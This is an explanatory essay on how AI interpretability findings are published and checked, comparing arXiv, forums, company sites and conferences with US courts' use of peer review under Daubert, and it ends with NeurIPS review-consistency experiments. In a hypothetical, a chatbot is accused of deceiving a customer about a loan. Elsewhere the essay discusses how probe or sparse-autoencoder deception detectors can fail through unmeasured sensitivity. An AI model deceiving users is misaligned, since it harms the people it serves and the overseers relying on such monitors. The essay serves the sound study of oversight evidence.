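# Peer review and its substitutes for AI interpretability findings

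## Where interpretability findings are published and what is checked first

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model as it turns an input into an output. A modern language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and nobody designs the steps by which it reaches an answer. Researchers try to work out those steps by measuring the model's internal activity and sometimes altering it. Much of their work reaches readers without peer review, the process in which an editor or programme committee picks experts to assess a manuscript before accepting it. Researchers post the work on a discussion forum, on their company's website, or as a preprint, a paper made public (usually on the repository arXiv) before peer review or without it.

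This matters once someone relies on the work. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model does not deceive users, citing a detector that read the model's internal activity and found no sign of deception. The only description of the detector is a post on the developer's site. The regulator has to decide how much the evidence is worth and probably cannot rerun the experiment.

American judges have a similar problem with expert witnesses. Under the Daubert standard, which the Supreme Court set out in 1993, a federal judge decides whether expert scientific testimony is reliable enough to hear. One factor the judge considers is whether the theory or technique has been peer reviewed and published (the peer-review factor). The standard is a useful template outside court because it is meant for non-specialists who, like the regulator, have to judge a method before relying on it.

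### What an interpretability finding claims

An interpretability finding is a claim about what a model's internal activity represents or how it produces a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, sorts the methods into families that differ in the evidence they give and how strong a claim they support.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. To build one for truth, they might feed the model a few thousand statements, half true and half false ("Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan"), record the activity at one layer for each statement, and train the classifier to tell the true statements from the false ones. If it then sorts new statements correctly, they conclude that the activity at that layer carries information about truth. This doesn't show that the model uses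 the information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. The regulator's deception detector would most likely be a probe.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into many components, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers hope each component will match one recognisable concept, which single neurons often don't because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, working on one of its Claude models, found a component that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The finding is the component's label, which can be wrong in two ways. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), the interpretability team separated specificity (how likely the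 text is to concern the bridge, given that the component is active) from sensitivity (how likely the component is to be active, given that the text concerns the bridge). The team had found specificity easier to measure. To measure sensitivity, it had Claude search 160,000 snippets of text for relevant passages, but this did not yield enough data for the bridge because the topic is rare.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The usual textbook example is the induction head. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict that B comes next. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how some attention heads (parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another) search for an earlier A and work with other heads that attend to whatever followed it. This claim is causal, so it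 goes further than a probe result, and researchers can test it by disabling or altering the components and watching the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting another one.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

Researchers use the terms "reproduction", "replication" and "robustness test" inconsistently, so they are defined here with a truth probe as the example. A reproduction reruns the original code on the original data to see whether the numbers match. A replication tests the same claim with newly written code, new data or another model, for example by training a probe on a different company's model with new statements about chemistry instead of cities. A result can reproduce exactly and still fail to replicate on the chemistry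 statements. A robustness test checks whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices of method, such as reading a neighbouring layer or using a simpler classifier.

In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the Anthropic team described trying to "reproduce" a main result of its own 2021 paper, a set of tables suggesting that one-layer language models follow rules of the form "if this word came earlier and that word is the current one, make a third word more likely". Because the team trained new models, this was a replication in the terms used here. It was fiddly because the tables depended more than the team had expected on subtle details of training. Robustness tests are meant to find this kind of dependence, and rerunning the old code on the old model would not have revealed it. In the best runs, roughly 25 to 75% of the entries made sense as rules. The team advised suspicion of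 any table where less than about 10% did, since a researcher reading it may be interpreting patterns that aren't real.

### Who checks what before a text appears

arXiv is the usual first stop. Its moderators are volunteers with terminal degrees in their subjects. Before a submission goes public they look at whether it is a self-contained piece of research, in the right category and of interest to scholars, and they may decline it for lack of originality or significance, or because it contains plagiarised or falsified content. They do not referee it. arXiv warns authors that moderation is not peer review, and moderators give no feedback on the work.

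arXiv has tightened its submission rules since late 2025, largely because AI tools have made papers easy to produce. In computer science, where most interpretability work sits, it now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them following peer review. Ordinary research papers are unaffected by this rule, as The Decoder reported. arXiv relies on outside reviewers for review articles and position papers because it lacks the resources to check them in depth itself. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed the endorsement of an established arXiv author in the same field, whereas an email address at a reputable institution used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026).

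In May 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI-generated content, such as invented references (ETV Bharat, 2026). A moderator flags the paper, a section chair must independently confirm the evidence, and after the ban the author may post only work that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. On 1 October 2026 arXiv also began limiting authors in every category to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this limit a stopgap. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice the 20,569 of September 2024, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

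All these rules concern who may post, how often, and whether authors have read their own text. None of them requires a specialist to check whether the truth probe would have scored just as well on a badly chosen control. For a regulator, an arXiv number on an interpretability experiment shows when the paper was posted and that it passed a screening for form, subject and obvious misconduct, but little else.

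Findings posted on the forums get less checking. LessWrong is a public discussion site, and the AI Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. LessWrong moderators look over new users' first contributions, while members' posts on the Alignment Forum appear directly. Neither site assigns an expert to test a claim before readers see it. Any scrutiny comes afterwards, in comments and votes, and depends on who happens to take an interest.

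A company research update is a finding that an AI company publishes on its own site, with no outside editor, so the company decides what appears. The pieces in Anthropic's July 2024 updates do name an editor as well as authors. Adam Jermyn edited Chris Olah's notes, and Olah edited the piece on the one-layer tables. The editors and authors belong to the same team, though, and an outsider cannot tell what an editor questioned or what changed as a result. An update may have had more careful readers than many conference papers, but the regulator has no way of knowing.

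Workshops, small meetings mostly held alongside conferences, vary a great deal. Many have reviewers read submissions briefly and let authors submit the same work to a conference later. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models that first met in 2018, publishes proceedings. Some other workshops have been invitation-only. Readers therefore need to look up the workshop to know much about how a paper presented there was checked.

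Machine learning conferences carry out full peer review, and acceptance at a leading one counts as proper publication, unlike in most sciences. The three large general conferences are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A programme committee sends each anonymised submission to several reviewers, the authors reply to the reviews, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. The conferences accept between 20 and 30% of submissions. Reviewers have a few weeks to review several papers each, and they don't have to run the code.

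*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that takes submissions year-round. Its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Lack of novelty or likely impact is not grounds for rejection. This arguably suits the regulator better than a conference does, since a conference reviewer may reject a sound paper for being dull or accept an exciting one with slightly weak evidence.

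Publishing through a journal takes time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and 28 co-authors from universities, non-profit groups and companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, appeared on arXiv on 27 January 2025. TMLR published the reviewed version that September. A paragraph cited from the unreviewed text in June could be cited as peer reviewed in October, so a careful citation would specify the version. Because the paper is a review article, arXiv's present rule for computer science would have kept it off the site until it had been accepted for publication. An ordinary experimental paper could still be posted immediately.

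Work on one technique can also go through several channels at about the same time. Anthropic published its first large SAE study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, on its own site in October 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working separately on the same idea, published their peer-reviewed SAE paper at ICLR 2024. Somebody defending SAEs as a technique can cite the reviewed paper, but the ICLR reviewers did not check the labels in the Anthropic study.

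### Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread

Much influential work is published on a company site, partly because of an accident of publishing history. Distill was a volunteer-run online journal for interactive articles on machine learning. Between March 2020 and April 2021 it published the Circuits thread, a series by researchers at OpenAI in which Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the attempt to reverse engineer a network's computations. Distill had reviewers, and its editors gave authors an unusual amount of help, spending more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and prose of some early articles.

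Distill also struggled to keep its reviews independent. People in a small community tend to know each other, so the journal often had to bring in an outside acting editor to resolve a conflict of interest (Distill, 2018). The editors expected this to become less of a problem as the team grew. Three years later, they were still explaining why so many articles had editors among their authors, and mentors who had spent weeks on an article still had to decide whether to accept it. On 2 July 2021, the journal announced a one-year hiatus that could be extended indefinitely (Distill, 2021). The editors were burnt out, their review process had slowed to the pace of an ordinary journal, and they no longer believed that a journal was the right format. They thought self-publication was the future for most articles.

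By then several researchers from the Circuits thread had moved to Anthropic. In December 2021 they published their first paper on language models on Anthropic's own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. According to the site's description of the project, they would previously have submitted such work to Distill for its interactive format, but with Distill on hiatus they followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had built websites for his projects. Olah was one of the four people who drafted Distill's farewell and has been a leading author at Anthropic since, so he helped both to make the case for self-publication and to produce its best-known example. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit one of the site's papers, the 2023 SAE study, with prompting a flurry of follow-up work at universities and rival companies.

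The site's writers openly hold different posts to different standards. Since May 2023, the site has carried collections of short notes called *Circuits Updates* alongside its long papers. In the July 2024 issue, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, and not like a mature paper. Some notes describe work that the team expects to publish properly later, and others make minor points that it will probably never write up. The request is reasonable among researchers, who know what a lab meeting is like. But a developer who offers such a note to a regulator as evidence of safety is claiming more for it than its writers did, and a hurried reader could miss the difference because notes and papers appear on the same site under the same name.

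### How much of the work has passed review

Nobody seems to have published the share of interpretability findings that have been peer reviewed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, comes closest. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, 55,794 in all. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, and 657 of those (28%) as interpretability, the largest of the 17 topics. Accepted safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, which was still to come.

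The peer-reviewed literature on interpretability is growing quickly, and AI companies contribute to it. Across all safety topics, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the accepted papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. But the count leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, which the paper describes as a large part of safety work, so the 657 can't be expressed as a share of all interpretability work. The figure is also imprecise. The classifier had to choose between "AI safety" and a neighbouring class that included explainable AI, and the paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, so some papers that a specialist would call interpretability were probably put in the other class. The count has not been peer reviewed, but the code, the prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper have been released, so readers can check them.

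### Arguments over the informal channels

Distill's editors made the fullest case for doing without journals. They argued that self-publication is fast, allows any format, and doesn't require a paper to fit an existing journal's scope. They also thought it gets people to review for better reasons. An author who asks colleagues for comments wants them soon and can chase them, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether the paper gets published. In formal review, authors have the most at stake but the least control, and reviewers are overloaded. The editors doubted that journal review catches many errors. They had noticed that reviewers put in far more effort when a paper seemed to matter to the community and their review would itself count as a contribution.

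Most of this is persuasive as an account of how researchers help each other, but it is less helpful to the regulator, because informal review leaves no record, and a colleague who finds a serious flaw can mention it privately and leave the author to decide what to do. The Distill editors also made an exception for some papers, such as COVID research, where they thought the public had a compelling interest in avoiding misinformation. They wanted reviewing effort to go to important and controversial papers like these rather than to the thousands read by only a handful of specialists. A finding cited to show that a widely used model is safe belongs in the same group, so by the editors' reasoning it should get more outside scrutiny than the average paper, but it may get none if it is published on a company site.

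Some researchers gave a different reason for avoiding academic venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the alignment community, the researchers most worried about catastrophic risks from AI, advised against publishing interpretability work because it might speed up dangerous capabilities, while others wanted more contact with academics. The worry may be sound, but it is an odd reason to prefer a public forum, which anyone building AI systems can read. It supports publishing less, or later, but doesn't affect whether experts should check what is published.

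The main drawback Saphra and Wiegreffe describe is isolation. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016, and had the BlackboxNLP workshop from 2018 and a track at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2020. The mechanistic interpretability community developed separately. Its methods came from work on image models, and many of its members came from outside NLP or outside machine learning altogether. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its results on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know it existed. When its members began publishing at conferences, the older community complained that they were rediscovering known results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one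 widely read paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

Baselines determine whether a result means anything. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that in early probing studies, many designs seemed to extract more information from random embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words, here without any training) than from trained ones. The classifier was learning the task itself, so its accuracy was weak evidence about the model. NLP researchers spent several years developing controls for this. Someone who builds a truth probe without knowing about these controls can report an impressive accuracy that a random network would have matched. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many of the same criticisms apply to SAEs.

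The episode only partly supports peer review, however. Reviewers at ICLR and ACL accepted some of the early probing papers despite their missing baselines, and the correction came from later papers. The academic venues did provide a common record, where critics could find the work and later authors could be expected to know the criticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe did some of the earlier NLP work they describe, and part of their evidence for the clash comes from social media posts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the other side's answer, that detailed mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight than the older methods, and describes the dispute as ending in a productive exchange.

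A year earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe were more guarded, noting that mechanistic researchers had started to submit to the general machine-learning conferences but not to the specialised NLP tracks and workshops. The ACL's preprint rules, which it has since changed, had deterred some of them. The people who know the probing literature review for the specialised venues, so a paper submitted only to a general conference may be accepted without any reviewer knowing which baseline to ask for.

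## What courts ask of peer review and publication

The peer-review factor goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two children with serious birth defects, and their parents had sued the manufacturer over the mothers' use of the drug during pregnancy. The company's expert had read more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin causes malformations. The families accepted this account of the literature but responded with eight experts, who relied on test-tube and animal experiments, the drug's chemical resemblance to substances known to cause birth defects, and "reanalyses" of the published human studies, in which an expert recalculated the results from other researchers' data.

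The trial judge excluded the reanalyses because they had not been published or peer reviewed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1991), complaining that the experts had produced the reanalyses "solely for use in litigation". The suspicion was reasonable, because an expert who reanalyses another team's data can choose which patients to compare and which to leave out, and one working for a side in a lawsuit has a reason to favour that side. Both courts were applying the Frye test, which came from a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. Under that test, a technique was admissible only if it was generally accepted in its field. The courts used publication as the measure of acceptance, so the lack of review was enough to exclude the reanalyses.

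All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test. Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, mentions neither general acceptance nor peer review. Its current wording, in force since December 2023, requires the party calling the expert to show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the expert has reliably applied those methods to the case. Peer review appears only in the guidance on judging reliability that seven of the justices gave in 1993.

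### The passage in Daubert

Justice Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, offered "general observations" and declined to set out a checklist. He began with testing, and called it a key question whether a theory or technique can be tested and has been. Peer review and publication came second, as "another pertinent consideration". Error rates and the standards controlling a technique's use followed, and general acceptance came last. Later lists order the factors differently. The Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), a decision on DNA software, lists peer review fourth of five. The order doesn't affect how much a factor counts, since the U.S. Supreme Court called the inquiry flexible and gave no factor a fixed weight.

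Blackmun wrote that publication is only one element of peer review and that a court cannot insist on it. Citing the literature on peer review for both points, he reasoned that publication does not necessarily go together with reliability and that journals sometimes fail to publish well-grounded but innovative theories. He added that some propositions are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest to be published". He still thought judges should ask about review. Submitting work to the scrutiny of other scientists is part of good science, he wrote, partly because it makes it more likely that someone will detect a serious flaw in the method. He concluded that publication in a peer-reviewed journal, or the lack of it, is relevant but not decisive.

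The paragraph treats a broad and a narrow idea of review as the same. Blackmun's reason, that scrutiny exposes flaws, applies wherever competent people examine work closely, but he told judges to look for publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which is much narrower. The difference hardly mattered in most sciences in 1993, but it matters for a good deal of interpretability work. An Alignment Forum post that drew forty critical comments from specialists may have received more scrutiny than a conference paper that three tired reviewers accepted and nobody read afterwards, though only the paper has the formal credential.

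The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a guide for judges, paraphrases the factor as "peer review or publication", where the Court had written "and". Read literally, the paraphrase would let a company research update satisfy the factor as soon as the company posted it. A judge probably shouldn't give that one word much weight, because the Court cared about the factor as a way to detect flaws, and posting a text does not detect any.

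A company could also argue that its finding falls under the allowance for unpublished work. "Too particular" fits quite well, because few journals would want a paper on the label of one component in one version of one model. "Too new" is harder to defend. The leading conferences have accepted hundreds of interpretability papers, so there are people who can review such work. Even if the allowance applies, it only explains why a finding has had no outside review, and the party calling the expert would still have to show by other means that the finding is reliable.

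Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, thought the Court should not have given this guidance. He noted that 22 outside groups had filed briefs, largely about scientific method, validity and peer review, which he considered far from the expertise of judges. He also objected that the Court's general observations were vague because it had not applied them to any testimony. That objection was fair, since the justices sent the case back without deciding whether the Bendectin reanalyses were good enough.

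The same three judges who had ruled in 1991 reconsidered the case in the Ninth Circuit's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995). They again excluded the testimony, this time under Rule 702, according to the case summary in ELR's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995). Other courts still quote what they said about the value of publication. They said that when a reputable journal accepts research after the "usual rigors of peer review", that is a significant sign that other scientists take it seriously and that it meets "at least the minimal criteria of good science". This is a modest claim, since work can meet minimal criteria and still be wrong. By peer review, the judges meant a "bona fide process" in which publication depends on the verdict of other experts. Review by an editor on the author's own team would probably not qualify.

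### When the developers wrote the studies

Courts generally do not discount studies because a technique's developers wrote them. This matters for interpretability because companies write most of what is known about the insides of their own models. The leading decision is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The pistol had skin cells from three people on it, and the state police laboratory analysed the mixture with STRmix, a program that works out how much each person contributed and compares the result with a suspect's DNA. The program calculated that the DNA profile was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was a contributor than if he was not.

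The trial judge excluded this evidence. On peer review, she wanted studies by people independent of the program's developers, and there were few. The government had cited 19 publications from the website of John Buckleton, who created STRmix. Buckleton was an author of 18 of them, according to a defence filing put online by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers. By the time of the trial judge's hearing, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had dealt with STRmix, and at least two were by people who had no part in developing it.

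The Sixth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that the trial judge had asked the wrong question. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal typically satisfies this factor, and the authors need not be independent because the reviewers are. Chief Judge Sutton, who wrote the opinion, quoted an earlier description of peer review as anonymous assessment of an experimenter's "methods, data, and conclusions on paper". He noted that Buckleton is a civil servant in New Zealand and that the proceeds from STRmix go to a government institute, but said a for-profit developer would have made no difference. He observed that private companies had produced many scientific breakthroughs, including COVID-19 vaccines.

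An anonymous reviewer who sees only a developer's manuscript can spot a bad statistical test or a missing control, but normally cannot tell whether the developer ran ten experiments and wrote up the best three. Independent researchers who run their own experiments can find that out, and the trial judge presumably wanted that check. The Sixth Circuit accepted that independent studies make a method more reliable and called them perhaps the scientific ideal, but did not require them.

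In *Anderson*, decided in March 2026, the Third Circuit went somewhat further. Cybergenetics, a private company, had used its program TrueAllele to link Hunter Anderson to a gun, and its founder was the government's expert. He relied on 42 validation studies. Eight had passed peer review, and he had helped to write seven of those. The court said his authorship was of little consequence and a matter for cross-examination. It found that the peer review factor gave "substantial additional support" to the software's reliability because the reviewers were anonymous, independent scientists.

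Of the evidence in these cases, the other 34 studies are the most similar to preprints and company reports. The court mentioned all 42 studies when it considered whether anyone had tested TrueAllele, but only the eight when it considered peer review. An expert might similarly be able to use an unreviewed replication of an interpretability finding as evidence that someone has tested the claim.

Anderson's lawyers also had substantial access to the program. They did not get the source code, which the court thought they didn't need, but they had the algorithm, the use of a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory, and a log of changes to the code. If they had found a way to make the program fail, they could have shown the judge. An outsider who doubts a company's finding about a closed model usually cannot read the model's internal activity, so the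 argument that the other side can run its own tests would be much weaker for such a finding.

The Third Circuit was also unpersuaded by a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found too little public data for an external and independent assessment of this kind of software. The Ninth Circuit had relied partly on a draft of that report in a 2024 ruling about STRmix. The Third Circuit said external review beyond peer review had never been decisive. A scientist would probably give NIST's finding more weight than the court did.

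### Peer-reviewed work that judges kept out

Passing peer review does not guarantee that a court will admit an expert's opinion. In the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup, a man with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma sued the manufacturer, Monsanto. His only expert on whether glyphosate, the active ingredient, can cause the disease in people was Luoping Zhang. Her opinions were all contained in two peer-reviewed articles she had co-authored, and only one dealt with the available studies of human populations. That article was a 2019 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of six earlier studies. Faegre Drinker's *Peer Review Can’t Save “Junk Science” from FRE 702 Judicial Gatekeeping* (2024), a law firm's note on the ruling, points out that the meta-analysis appeared before Zhang had any part in the litigation. The old complaint against the Bendectin experts, that they had done their calculations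 for a lawsuit, therefore did not apply to her.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California heard Zhang's testimony in April 2024 and excluded it that June. In *Pretrial Order No. 293*, he also gave judgment to Monsanto without a trial. He found several flaws in the meta-analysis, each enough to justify exclusion, and called it junk science. He wrote that a court cannot admit such work "simply because it survived some prepublication peer-review process".

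Zhang's meta-analysis had been in print for about five years. Schachtman Law's *Zhang’s Glyphosate Meta-Analysis Succumbs to Judicial Scrutiny* (2024) says that judges had not examined it critically before this case, and that the court had to look at it closely because Zhang relied on nothing else. The article, by a lawyer who writes about scientific evidence, suggests that the recent amendment of Rule 702 may have encouraged the judge. The ruling also affected two more Roundup cases. When Monsanto moved to exclude Zhang from them, the plaintiffs withdrew her, as the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 300* (2024) records.

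The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012) is closer to interpretability, because the expert claimed to detect deception from activity inside the brain. Semrau, a psychologist charged with healthcare fraud, wanted to call Steven Laken as an expert witness. Laken's company sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. He and his colleagues had reported high accuracy in several peer-reviewed articles. The magistrate judge counted in Semrau's favour that the theories had received "some peer review and publication". The appeals court repeated this without disagreeing, and noted the government's remark that most of the research came from Laken.

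The appeals court nevertheless upheld the exclusion of Laken's testimony, on other grounds. Its main concerns were that nobody had properly tested the technique outside the laboratory and that Laken's tests on Semrau differed from those in the studies. The published work helped the case against his testimony. One article by Laken and his co-authors had warned that people lying about a mock crime do not face the jeopardy that real suspects do, and the court quoted the warning at length.

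### A badge or a signal

Legal critics think judges too often check only whether a publication exists. for-sci-law's *More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a blog about forensic science and the law, agreed with the outcome in *Semrau* but called the treatment of peer review superficial. It argued that the existence of peer-reviewed articles means nothing until somebody examines what they contain and how other scientists reacted to them. On this view, the magistrate judge should not have given Semrau any credit for "some peer review" before asking whether the reviewed articles supported the way Laken wanted to use them.

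Faegre Drinker adds that peer-reviewed status has become easier to get. Predatory journals will print almost anything for a fee, and some other journals have relaxed their reviewing or do none. Even respectable publishers have retracted papers after discovering that authors had arranged fake reviews of their own work. A judge who checks only whether a paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal will miss these problems.

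The critics have a stake in the outcome. Faegre Drinker's note appeared on its product-liability blog, under a notice that the site contains attorney advertising, and companies that defend against these suits benefit when courts look past a plaintiff's publications. In *Gissantaner*, a criminal defendant attacked the published studies. Lawyers tend to raise the limits of peer review when the other side's expert has passed it. But the argument on for-sci-law doesn't depend on anyone's interest, and it is hard to answer. If an article's content decides whether it supports the testimony, the fact that it was reviewed is at most a reason to start with some confidence.

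The Supreme Court claimed only that scrutiny raises the chance of catching a flaw. Reviewers can still miss many flaws, and experiments have measured how many they miss. Sutton compared scientific journals with American law reviews, whose editors are students. He thought that convincing professionals in one's own field to publish a piece was very different from convincing lawyers in training. A judge with no scientific background can also easily find out whether a reputable journal or conference reviewed a paper. Judge Chhabria needed a hearing and a long dispute between well-funded parties to work through a meta-analysis, and most cases will not get that much attention.

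The value of peer review as a signal also depends on how researchers in the field usually publish. Epidemiologists normally publish in journals, and more than 30 studies of Bendectin had appeared there, so a set of reanalyses that nobody had sent to a journal looked suspicious. Interpretability researchers at AI companies often publish even their best work on their own sites, so the absence of peer review is weaker evidence against an interpretability finding than it was against the reanalyses. But the judge still has no outside assessment of the finding, which limits how much this helps the company.

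### An expert who relies on a company's SAE finding

None of these decisions concerned the inside of an AI model, so they apply to interpretability only by analogy. In a hypothetical case, a customer sues an AI company, claiming that its chatbot deceived her about the terms of a loan. The company calls Dr Mora, an interpretability expert, who testifies that the model was not being deceptive because a component the company has labelled "deception" stayed inactive while the model wrote its answer. The label comes from an SAE study on the company's own site. This case raises three separate questions about review, which courts have sometimes merged.

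**Has anyone reviewed the method?** Dr Mora can point to the ICLR paper by Cunningham and colleagues and to later conference papers on sparse autoencoders. Under *Gissantaner* that might well satisfy the factor, but much depends on how broadly the judge describes the method. The company's lawyers will say the method is the use of sparse autoencoders, which reviewers have assessed many times. The customer's lawyers will say it is the inference from an inactive component to an honest answer, and ask which reviewers have assessed that. The narrower description seems better because her opinion depends on that inference. The Supreme Court made a related point in *Daubert* when it said that scientific validity for one purpose is not necessarily validity for another. In its example, the phases of the moon can show whether a night was dark, but without further evidence they can't show whether someone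 was likely to behave irrationally that night.

**Has anyone reviewed this application of the method?** The ICLR reviewers never saw the company's "deception" label or the conversation about the loan. No court would expect a journal to have reviewed one conversation, and in *Gissantaner* the Sixth Circuit considered the application separately, under the part of Rule 702 that requires the expert to have applied the method reliably. The court relied heavily on the police laboratory's own validation. Gissantaner's supposed share of the DNA was 7%, or about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram). The laboratory had tested its copy of STRmix on a mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4%, and on another in which the smallest contribution was 26 picograms. The method had therefore worked on samples at least as hard as the one in the case. A peer-reviewed article pooling validation data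 from 31 laboratories supported the same conclusion.

For Dr Mora, the equivalent would be to count how often the component became active in a set of conversations where researchers know the model gave deceptive answers, some as subtle as the one about the loan. This rate is the component's sensitivity, which Anthropic's team struggled to measure even for a Golden Gate Bridge component. If the component is active in only a third of deceptive answers, its inactivity in the loan conversation proves very little. Researchers could most easily obtain known deception by instructing the model to lie, much as Laken's subjects lied about a staged theft, but *Semrau* suggests that a judge could doubt whether the results apply to uninstructed lies.

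**Was the reviewer independent?** The appeals court in *Gissantaner* thought the trial judge was wrong to look for independent authors. Dr Mora may therefore rely on studies by the company's own staff, and under *Anderson* it would hardly matter if she had written them herself. But both courts excused the authors' interest because anonymous outsiders had reviewed the work. That reason doesn't apply if the only person who checked the company's study was a colleague of its authors. The independent reviewers at ICLR assessed a different text. A lawyer could accurately tell the jury that independent experts have peer reviewed sparse autoencoders, and a juror might easily take this to cover the label too.

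On these facts, Dr Mora looks more like Laken than like the STRmix witnesses. Her technique has been peer reviewed, but she has no error rate for the conditions in which she is using it. A judge who followed *Anderson* closely might still admit her testimony and leave the gaps to cross-examination, particularly if the company gave the customer's experts access to the model.

The judge could also commission a review, since Rule 706 allows a court to appoint its own expert. The trial judge in *Gissantaner* appointed two, but one turned out to be president of the firm that employed the defendant's expert and had already worked on the case for the defence. A neutral expert would probably be even harder to find in interpretability, which is a much smaller field than forensic DNA analysis.

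## How well peer review finds errors

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court did not say how often peer review catches serious flaws, and experiments have only partly answered the question. Most measure whether reviewers agree with each other or whether a paper changes after review. Only a few measure whether reviewers find errors the experimenters already knew about.

### Two committees for the same paper

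The best-known experiments took place at NeurIPS. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees, an experiment they revisited in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%). The first committee accepted 43 papers in total and the second rejected 21 of those, so for about half of the accepted papers, acceptance depended on which committee reviewed them.

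*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the trial at NeurIPS 2021, which received more than five times as many submissions as the 2014 conference. Two committees judged the same 882 papers and disagreed on 203 (23%). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%. As in 2014, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for oral or "spotlight" presentation, and only three papers were on both lists. A regulator who is told that a developer's detector paper was a NeurIPS spotlight therefore learns very little more than that NeurIPS accepted it.

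None of this directly measures correctness, because reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and interesting. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a score is personal by treating it as a sum:

score = shared view of the paper + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

In a model fitted to about 6,000 review scores, the reviewers' shared view of a paper had a variance of 1.28, leniency 0.24 and personal opinion 1.27. Leniency is easy to correct for. After that correction, almost exactly half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

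Cortes and Lawrence call the shared half "objective quality", but it is only what the reviewers agree on, and they can agree on a mistake. The two chairs similarly note that committees accepting papers by their number of references would agree perfectly but still choose the wrong papers.

Disagreement is more informative when it concerns a fact. If one committee finds that a proof is false and the other accepts the paper, one of them has missed something. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers because of such flaws, including one that the other committee had chosen as a spotlight. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both papers.

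The organisers also asked the senior reviewers in charge of the split papers why the committees had disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203. The reviewers described the paper as borderline in 48% of the responses. In other responses, they said one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. So a full NeurIPS committee can miss a fatal flaw, but the trial can't show how often, because it had no way to detect flaws that both committees missed.

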